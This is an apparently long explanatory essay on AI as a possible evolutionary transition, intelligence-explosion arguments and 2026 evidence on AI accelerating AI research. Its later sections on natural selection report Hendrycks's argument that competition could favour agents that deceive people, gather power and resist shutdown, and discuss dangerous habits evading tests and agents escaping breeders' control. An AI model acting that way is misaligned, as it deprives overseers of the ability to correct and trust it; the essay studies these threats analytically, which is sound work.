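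A single superintelligence could persist and grow without having offspring, in which case it would fail the individuality criterion. It might meet the inheritance criterion, since a trained neural network stores skills as billions of numbers, which engineers can copy exactly but can't read as text. But today's models already store skills this way, so meeting that criterion wouldn't depend on superintelligence.

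McShea's point about slow adaptation concerns changes that arise by chance, so it applies less to a machine that can redesign itself on purpose. Such a machine could end human dominance without being a transition in individuality. The asteroid impact that helped kill off the dinosaurs also changed the course of evolution without being a major transition.

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg consider a similar system that is spread through the world's institutions and changes its own code but doesn't replicate. By analogy with the complex cell, AI would become the information centre that coordinates memory and decisions, while humans would provide the reproduction, energy and bodies. This requires humans and AI to become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the two together. Rainey and Hochberg grant that the analogy is imperfect,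 because the bacterium had its own line of descent, whereas people made AI, as they made agriculture.

*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists early signs of such a transition. AI influences people's choice of partner, career and education. People train AI, which then shapes their behaviour, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. These are signs of dependence, which is not enough for a transition, since people also depend on electricity. If everyone uses the same global AI, differences in how many children people have can't favour one version of it over another. Rival blocs with separate AIs would provide some variation, but there would be only a few blocs, and they would still need to produce offspring blocs.

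Rainey (2026) accepts this limit in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, writing that language models broadly fit the description of a lasting system without descendants. Companies retrain the models and keep the improvements, but the models don't reproduce independently. They can affect which people leave descendants, but as long as humans and AI don't reproduce as a unit, the theory of individuality largely doesn't apply to the combination.

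### A partnership that parents pass on

Rainey's 2023 paper describes a different arrangement, which would meet the individuality criterion, and an experiment showing how it could start. The experimenters filled 60 wells with equal numbers of two bacterial strains, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they chose the wells at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to yellow, the colour of an even mixture, both strains survived. The strains had no prior tendency to cooperate, and the experimenters' rule for choosing wells made each mixture a unit of selection.

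Rainey calls such outside help scaffolding and argues that a law could do the same for people and AI. The arrangement has three conditions:

- Everyone has an AI device that learns from its user.
- The device affects how many children its user has.
- Each child receives a device with the contents of a parent's device copied onto it.

The AI wouldn't have to be in anyone's body or genes. *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model* makes the similar point that selection can act on a host and a microbe as a pair if they are inherited together more often than chance would predict, even if neither lives inside the other.

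Suppose half of all mothers have AI assistant A and half have assistant B, each child gets a copy of its mother's assistant, and mothers with A raise 10 per cent more children. After ten generations, or nearly three centuries, 72 per cent of people would have A. Genes that worked well with A would tend to spread with it, so people and the assistant would adapt to each other.

The first condition is partly in place, and the second may be too, since apps already influence whom people meet and marry. Today's AI mostly fails the third. Rainey points out that parents hand down phones with their apps and data. But companies replace the underlying models every few months and offer everyone the new version, so an inherited difference between A and B would have to survive hundreds of replacements. Personal records and settings might last longer. In 2023 Rainey called transitions of this kind "imminently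 realizable". That may be true of the law but not of the evolution that is supposed to follow, which would take human generations.

Hammers also affect survival, and their designs pass from one generation to the next. Rainey argues that AI is different because it learns from its user and responds immediately, so dependence could develop much faster.

In the 2026 paper, Rainey asks more generally when something that a lineage makes for itself can become part of a new individual, which he calls an autogenic transition. Most products never become part of one. Duplicated genes remain part of the cell, and tools and language remain dependent on the people who use them. Occasionally a product escapes, as did a facial cancer of Tasmanian devils that began as one animal's own cells and now spreads from devil to devil as a separate, evolving lineage. For a product to be incorporated instead, the maker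 and the product have to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as a unit. Rainey considers three routes for AI.

| Route | What it requires | Present AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | AI persists and changes which people leave descendants | Broadly fits, but humans and AI don't reproduce as a unit |
| Separate AI lineages | AI reproduces with inherited variation, and its success becomes tied to that of human partners | Language models don't reproduce independently |
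| Inheritance in families | A stable rule gives each child an AI derived from its parents' | Some devices and data pass down, but without such a rule |

The route through separate lineages requires what Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry call evolvable AI, and a reason for the two partners' interests to align. Schönfeldt notes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it is still unclear how humans and replicating AI could enter such a process.

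Rainey suggests that such a transition might begin with businesses, which vary and compete but don't normally reproduce. If a company's routines, training and decisions were all in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff, and the new company would resemble its parent. This could happen much faster than inheritance in families. However, employees could still resign, and they would have children whether or not the company reproduced. Companies might become units of selection, but humans would not have become parts that reproduce only within them.

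Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that humans and AI could complete a transition and become a single evolutionary individual without becoming a single mind. Humans also might not be in charge of that individual. Rainey warns that they could end up in the position of mitochondria within a cell.

### How a transition differs from a singularity

Vinge's hard takeoff could be over in less than a hundred hours, whereas the complex cell took far longer to evolve. According to *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, many of the gene duplications behind the cell's features had already happened in the host's lineage before the mitochondrion's ancestors split from their closest known relatives. A more recent merger may still be in progress. An ancestor of the amoeba *Paulinella* engulfed a photosynthetic bacterium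 about 60 million years ago, and Szathmáry lists the result among transitions that have so far had only limited effects.

The first steps of a transition can be quick, though. In a 2012 experiment, William Ratcliff's team selected yeast that sank fast, and within 60 days the yeast had evolved into clusters of cells that reproduced by breaking apart. Software can change even faster, but a partnership between people and software that passes from parent to child can't evolve faster than people have children.

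Singularity forecasts often name a year, whereas biologists identify major transitions long afterwards. Someone watching two billion years ago would have seen one odd microbe among countless others. Szathmáry thinks biologists could tell that a transition was under way if independent reproducers were joining, benefiting from the union and developing a new form of inheritance. But he says "only phylogenetic time can tell" whether it would prove to be a major one, meaning the time it takes for new branches of life to spread. People inside a transition might find it especially hard to see. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, ask how anyone could assess guesses about a higher level that may not exist yet. Rainey adds that AI is easy to dismiss as a tool because it began as one.

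Older forms of life also survive major transitions. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler and more complex organisms come to coexist, as bacteria and animals do. This is some evidence that a new level of life need not replace the old one, but it gives little reason to expect any particular species to survive, since most species that ever lived are extinct.

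Finally, *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* models a major transition as a phase transition, like a change from liquid to solid, that happens at the point where two quantities, one for each level of organisation, become equal. A transition could therefore be a real break in evolution without any growth curve heading to infinity, and a date from such a curve can't be used to predict when a transition would come.

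## The intelligence explosion argument

Good's intelligence explosion argument explains what would cause a break from the past pattern, while growth curves and milestone lists only extend that pattern. If machines become better than people at designing machines, they can take over the work of improving themselves, and progress no longer depends on the number and speed of human engineers. Whether that leads to an explosion depends mostly on how much harder each improvement makes the next one.

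### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design a better machine than itself, but his argument does not rule out that each improvement would be smaller than the last. If successive improvements were 10 per cent, 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and so on, every machine would be better than the one before, but none would be more than about 11 per cent better than the first.

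The philosopher David Chalmers set out a more careful version in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI at the level of an average person, AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, which is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

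By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon" he means within decades, so he promises much less speed than Vinge did.

For the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should eventually be able to produce it too. The second premise requires a method that engineers can keep improving to produce greater intelligence. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but repeating the process doesn't make later children more intelligent. Today's AI training looks like a method that engineers can extend, since better algorithms and more computing power have kept producing better models.

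The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This would rule out the shrinking steps, because a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. His main example, according to Harris's *Summary*, a short account of the philosopher David Thorstad's critique, is Alan Turing. Turing was somewhat better at design than the average person, yet he designed a computer, while the average person designed hardly anything of importance. Thorstad replies that this shows high returns at one point on the scale, but the thesis has to hold all the way up. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably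 more intelligent than he was but didn't design the computer. The second reply is more damaging because it separates intelligence from the ability to design.

Each of Chalmers's premises carries the condition "absent defeaters". Some possible defeaters would limit ability. Intelligence may have a ceiling, returns may diminish, or machines might improve only at a narrow skill, such as writing AI code. Others would stop people or machines from using abilities they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was a more serious obstacle than a lack of ability.

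Deliberate prevention has turned out to be hard when restrictions cover only some models. In August 2026 the AI company OpenAI restricted work on its most capable class of model for security reasons. Within a week, computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on those models fell by 59 per cent. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that computing power used on other models rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

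### How high the returns must be

A simple model makes the dispute about returns precise. Let I be the intelligence of the best machines, which design their own successors, and suppose that

dI/dt = I^r

The exponent r describes how strongly intelligence speeds up its own growth. In the table, I starts at 1, and one unit of time is how long the first machines would take to double I if they never got any faster.

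| r | Formula | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 4.3 | 61 | Grows without limit, at a falling percentage rate |
| 1 | e^t | 2.3 | 6.9 | Exponential |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.9 | 0.999 | Infinite at t = 1 |

These formulas come from dividing both sides by I^r and integrating, which gives I^(1−r) = 1 + (1 − r)t for any r other than 1. If r is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at t = 1/(r − 1), and I becomes infinite. Von Foerster's population curve followed the same hyperbolic rule.

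Suppose each generation of machines thinks twice as fast as the one before, and the first redesign takes two years. If every redesign needs the same amount of thinking, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. In this formula, speed grows without limit as the total time approaches four years. In reality, physical limits would end the series earlier.

Now suppose each redesign needs three times as much thinking as the last. Each redesign doubles the machines' speed, so the redesigns take 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 years, and no intelligence explosion occurs.

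| Thinking needed for each redesign | First four redesigns, in years | Ten redesigns (about 1,000 times faster) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 2 |
| 1.5 times the last | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | 1.4 |
| 2 times the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | 1 |
| 3 times the last | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years | 0.4 |

In the second row, each redesign is harder than the one before, but there is still an explosion because the designers improve faster than the difficulty grows. If each redesign doubles the machines' speed, an opponent therefore has to show that the difficulty at least doubles each time as well.

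Even exponential growth may be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* points out that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most proponents assume hyperbolic growth for this reason. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

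A serious weakness in the model is that intelligence, unlike speed, has no natural units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. Any estimate of r therefore applies only to the scale used. Replacing the scores with their logarithms, for example, turns an exponential curve into a straight line and changes r from 1 to 0, although the machines are the same.

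### Human brains as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence about the returns to brainpower. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that our ape-like ancestors became human through a modest change in the brain. By Weber's figures, its volume roughly tripled. Natural selection worked as it had before and the brain's basic design stayed the same, yet humans gained abilities, such as travel to the Moon, far beyond those of their closest relatives. If returns to brainpower fell steeply, each further gain in ability should have needed far more selection than the last, but Yudkowsky saw no sign of that. He also suggested that improvements in the brain's "software" raised the returns to a larger brain, making it more worth the energy it used.

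The usual answer is that culture accounts for most of the human advantage over chimpanzees. Robin Hanson made this case against Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich later collected much of the evidence in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). European explorers repeatedly starved in places where local people had lived comfortably for thousands of years. The explorers had brains as good as anyone's, but didn't know which plants were poisonous or how to prepare them. In a 2007 experiment, Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on puzzles about space, quantity and causes, but were far better at learning from others.

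The timing also favours culture over brain size as the explanation for technological progress. People had brains of about the modern size 300,000 years ago but did not farm until about 12,000 years ago, and brains did not grow between the first farms and the Moon landings.

But culture needs a brain that can acquire it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, with the same teaching as children, don't learn to talk. The threefold growth in the human brain must have made an important difference, but we can't tell from the fossil record how much of our later success it explains. This evidence comes from one jump in one lineage, so it gives weak support to any particular value of r.

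AI models already learn from most of what people have written, so they can't gain a second time from discovering culture. But engineers can give what one copy of a model learns to every other copy exactly, without years of school. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that natural selection was not directed at producing technology, so technology arrived abruptly once the abilities behind it happened to help people survive. AI engineers try to make every model useful, he argued, so their progress should be more gradual.

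### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and limits

Thorstad thinks intelligence explosion arguments require an extraordinary rate of growth and give little evidence for it. His first objection is that good ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are found first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that chip research had risen eighteenfold.

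The chip figures support the case for an explosion. Chips doubled in capacity about every two years, or some 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the last, far below the twofold increase that would prevent an explosion in the simple model. Progress in chips never exploded because chips weren't doing the research. Companies had to hire more people, and the number of people didn't double every two years.

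Returns elsewhere are much worse. The same study's estimate for the American economy as a whole implies that each doubling of productivity would take more than eight times as much research as the one before. So the question is whether AI research is more like chip design or more like the rest of the economy.

Thorstad next objects that AI progress depends on better algorithms, computation, storage and much else, and the slowest of these to improve can hold back the rest. Physical and financial limits will also slow progress eventually, as engineers run out of room for transistors and companies run out of money. Proponents mostly accept that limits exist, but reply that these may lie far above human intelligence, in which case they would stop the explosion only after AI had far surpassed us.

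His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and computers plainly did not become 33 million times more intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

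Logarithmic returns in chess ratings come partly from the rating scale, which is itself logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady climb in rating is an exponential climb in the odds. Growth can also feed on itself despite logarithmic returns. If intelligence rises with the logarithm of hardware, and hardware's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to intelligence, then intelligence grows exponentially, though it does not become infinite in finite time.

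### An explosion in software alone

A feedback loop in software could be much faster than one in chip design, because better software can run on existing chips, while better chips have to be manufactured first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility for Forethought, a research group in Oxford, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If the number is more than one, and AI does all the research, progress accelerates without any new chips.

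In a follow-up the same year, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden put the figure at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Here are the estimates in the redesign table's terms, where any value below 2 produces an explosion.

| Field | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971 to 2014 | 1.14 times |
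| AI software, Forethought's central estimate | 1.8 times |
| AI software, Forethought's range | 1.2 to 5.7 times |
| Productivity of the whole American economy | 8.6 times |

The central estimate is only just explosive, with each doubling taking about 11 per cent less time than the one before. Much of the early speed would therefore come from the initial boost when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden guessed that this boost would be between twofold and 32-fold, and that software could improve by another 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at recent rates before reaching its limits. They concluded that such an explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

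These estimates are careful guesses with very wide ranges. The low end gives no explosion at all, and the returns come from human researchers whose computing power was growing at the same time. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow rapidly while the supply of chips stayed fixed, so they would have to share the same machines for their experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to test whether research labour can replace computing power. The two replaced each other easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounted for experiments having to keep up with the size of the leading models. There was little direct evidence at the time.

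### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

There is now more evidence from OpenAI, where AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, do a large share of the routine work. OpenAI reported that by mid-August agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. The company's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

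The agents are much better at some jobs than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts that success rate with a 75 per cent failure rate on code for running finished models. The 46 per cent average also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not all research. People still decide what to work on, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. If agents did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go only five times faster.

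The pace of progress matters more to the explosion argument than the number of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

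The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The 80 per cent matters even more, because progress can speed up without feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90 per cent to April 2024, long before agents did much research, and links it to new training methods. Distinguishing an intelligence explosion from a speed-up caused by human ideas requires knowing how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

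Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that a doubling in the pace of progress understates how much AI speeds up research work. AI assistance doesn't directly supply more chips or data, so the work itself must have sped up by much more than twofold. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support the case for an explosion. If doubling the pace of progress takes an eightfold speed-up in research work, then at the same returns, doubling it again takes a 64-fold speed-up in total.

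Another measurement avoids benchmarks. Language models are first trained to predict text, and their "loss" measures how badly they do it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. The change is striking, but only a few of the models date from after February 2026, and more computing power could lower loss, as could better ideas. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also does not mean sevenfold faster progress in ability.

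In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. He also writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains in ability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed. This supports Forethought's premise that better software can sustain progress without ever larger training runs. But experiments are still a bottleneck, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

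The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that any of this amounts to an intelligence explosion. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he compares the attempt to build self-improving AI to the attempt to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components, but nobody has got them to sustain one another, and he thinks AI that improves parts of itself under human direction is similarly far from improving itself indefinitely. He also asks what score a machine could have maximised to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

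If METR's estimate is roughly right, the parts already speed one another up, which weakens the comparison with chemistry. The loop can get faster while people are still part of it. His second point is harder to answer. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns tasks with clear right answers, and AI research may at some stage need a new idea that no existing test would reward. But an explosion could get a long way on ordinary engineering before it needed one.

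### Forecasts at the end of 2026

METR's estimate changed some forecasts considerably. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their forecasts had barely changed.

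Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers if it could not have both. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

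Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. Such a surprise is a good reason to revise a forecast, but also to trust the forecasting model less. They checked the result with simpler methods, several of which ignore any further speed-up from automation, and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of these methods use Anthropic's data or estimates by AI companies' own staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

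Ege Erdil, an economist of AI, expected a much longer wait. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), which predates METR's estimate, he argued that AI progress has depended on growing computing power and real-world data, which extra AI researchers can't simply replace.

The next year should help decide between them. If software feedback is strong, AI's contribution to the pace of progress should keep climbing through 2027, well beyond 1.7 times, even if the supply of chips grows no faster than before. If that contribution levels off at around two times while AI takes over more of the research, Erdil's bottleneck is probably real.

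### Whether fast AI makes a break in history

An intelligence explosion inside a few companies would not necessarily be a break in human history. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects because they change more slowly than the technology. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which make up much of what institutions do.

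Electricity is a good precedent. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories had access to electric power from the 1880s, but that electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of their mechanical power in 1899. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s. At first, owners only replaced one large steam engine with one large motor. They had to redesign their buildings around many small motors before electricity made much difference.

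The institutional argument is weak where it assumes that AI will have to work through existing organisations. A steam-powered factory couldn't redesign itself, but sufficiently capable AI might run a new company from the start, and that company's competitors would have to adapt or close. If AI could also direct robots well enough to build factories and laboratories, the delay David described would be much shorter. The argument is therefore strong against a break within months of better AI, but weaker against one within a decade or two.

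Some delays would remain even with very capable AI. Mathematics changed within months in 2026, partly because a computer can check a proof in hours. A drug designed by AI would still need years of trials, because observing its effects on patients over five years takes at least five years.

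## Whether natural selection will act on AI systems

The evolutionary claim requires AI systems that copy themselves, vary, and spread or die out without people choosing among them. Even if AI transformed the economy within a few years, that would not establish the claim. Some biologists think AI systems that evolve this way may appear soon. Their critics reply that AI evolves as dogs and wheat have, with people deciding which kinds reproduce.

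### What would count as copying and inheritance

The conditions for natural selection don't have to involve genes, and several parts of an AI system could meet them.

| Unit | Copying | Variation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | People duplicate the file of numbers that stores what it has learned | Further training, or merging two models | More people use it or build on it |
| Adapter, a small file that adjusts a model | Developers share it and add it to other models | Retraining or mixing | Developers keep it in later versions |
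| Prompt | People or programs reuse the text | Rewording, often by another model | It gets better results |
| Agent | A program starts another with the same instructions, tools and memory | The agent rewrites its code or notes | It gets more work, or more computers to run on |

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that inheritance can happen without copying, as long as each version resembles the one before. A company that trains a new model from scratch usually reuses much of the old model's data and design, so the new model resembles the old one.

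Variation is less certain. Computers copy files almost without error, and a lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes. Most variation in AI comes from training and from developers' deliberate changes.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, separates selection from other causes of change. Let z be a trait, w the number of copies that a thing leaves, and w̄ the average of w. From one generation to the next, the average of z changes by

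Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance is positive if things with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term covers changes during copying, where Δz is the difference between a copy and its original.

Even if AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, selection may not decide what they become, because developers can also change them directly. Suppose half of all AI agents ask permission for 20 per cent of their actions and half for 60 per cent, which makes an average of 40 per cent. If users copy the less cautious agents three times as often, the average falls to 30 per cent in the next generation. But if developers also retrain every copy to ask 15 percentage points more often, the average rises to 45 per cent, and the agents become more cautious overall even though selection favoured the less cautious ones.

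### Inherited learning and deliberate redesign

An AI agent's successors could inherit whatever it learned, because a developer, or the agent itself, can write the learning into the files that the next version starts from. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. A blacksmith's children, by contrast, don't inherit the strong arms that their parent built up at the forge.

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes other shortcuts. Developers can merge models or move an adapter from one model to another, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A capable agent might also work out which ability it lacks and find code for it online, whereas an organism depends on a chance mutation.

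These shortcuts would make AI change faster, but they could also make natural selection less important. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that selection explains less when improvements pass freely between lineages and designers make large leaps. Mixing between lineages is probably not much of an obstacle to selection, since bacteria constantly swap genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Foresight matters more, because an agent that can design a better successor doesn't need thousands of failed variants to find one.

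Boudry and Friederich add that a superintelligent AI would have little reason to submit to anything as clumsy as blind selection. That may be true of a single AI. But if many AIs compete, the ones whose designs spread will become common whether or not each plans ahead, just as many companies plan ahead and still go bankrupt.

### Hendrycks and the pressure of competition

Hendrycks thinks competition will push AI in a dangerous direction. Companies and armed forces that let AI make more decisions will tend to beat those that insist on checking everything, so the checks will gradually disappear. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will often get better results, so people will copy it. After many generations, agents that deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown could be common, even if nobody wanted them. A few careful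 developers couldn't prevent this, because less careful rivals would outcompete them.

His historical evidence is that developers gave up transparency for performance. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect, while the neural networks that replaced such programs work in ways that even their makers don't fully understand. This is good evidence that competition can override a safety property, but much weaker evidence that the winning systems will try to preserve themselves.

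Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly, as behaviour that spreads a system's information at the expense of others, with or without intent. He counts an AI that takes over someone's job as selfish. By that definition, power looms were selfish when they displaced weavers. Selection could favour AI that is selfish in this sense without producing AI that resists its owners.

One objection is that people select which AI systems get developed. Hendrycks answers that competition leaves people little choice, and that on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

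### AI as a domesticated species

In a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. They add that dogs meet them too, yet breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. They argue that Hendrycks uses a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection in the wild.

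One test of domestication is who controls reproduction. By that test, AI is domesticated for now, because companies decide which models to build, copy and retire. But domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed it for killing, as some people have bred dogs for fighting.

Competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators investigate every crash. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to fail, and that its inner workings are harder to understand.

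The comparison with airlines works best for faults that customers can see. A crash is public, and investigators can usually trace its cause, but an AI that quietly misleads its users may look like a good product. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how it became selfish.

A dangerous habit could arise by accident in training, and selection could then favour forms of it that tests miss. Suppose 1 per cent of new models have such a habit and a test catches nine in ten of them. About 0.1 per cent of the models that pass will still have the habit, in a form the test can't detect. If their successors inherit that form, repeating the test won't remove it, and developers would have to find a different one.

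### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 Szathmáry, the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which whatever spreads best in an open environment becomes common and people lose control.

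Artificial selection is already routine in AI research. Researchers improve prompts by varying them and keeping the best, and one program, AutoML-Zero, rediscovered basic machine learning ideas by evolving short programs from simple arithmetic.

The clearest example of a digital ecosystem is Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. In Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray hadn't programmed the interactions that evolved among them. Some programs became parasites that used their neighbours' copying code, their hosts evolved resistance, and other programs began to exploit the parasites.

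Replication doesn't have to be there at the start. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with random 32-byte programs, and some of them evolved the ability to copy themselves. When programs that solved polynomials got more chances to interact, compact and robust replicators appeared sooner. These experiments show that cheating and parasitism don't require intelligence. But they took place in closed worlds where copying was easy and nobody tried to stop it.

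Müller's team think some current AI research is moving towards an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right about this case, which belongs in the breeder scenario by the team's own definition.

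The team has a better argument that breeders can lose control too. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, neither of which helps an animal escape, but developers breed AI for intelligence, the main advantage that lets people control other species. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also reports the team's warning that danger could come well before human-level AI. For example, the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals despite having no intelligence.

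Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer. Programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them any harder to switch off. But a chess program has no information about the computer it runs on or the people who own it. An agent that writes software and uses the internet has skills that would help it escape, and those skills grow as developers improve it. Boudry's example still shows that a program can become more skilled without developing a motive to escape.

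The April paper's most dramatic claim is that evolvable AI could be a new major transition in evolution, a possible "Life 2.0". Szathmáry warned that AI might then "replace or at least dominate humans". The team note that AI doesn't yet maintain itself and that its evolution isn't yet open-ended.

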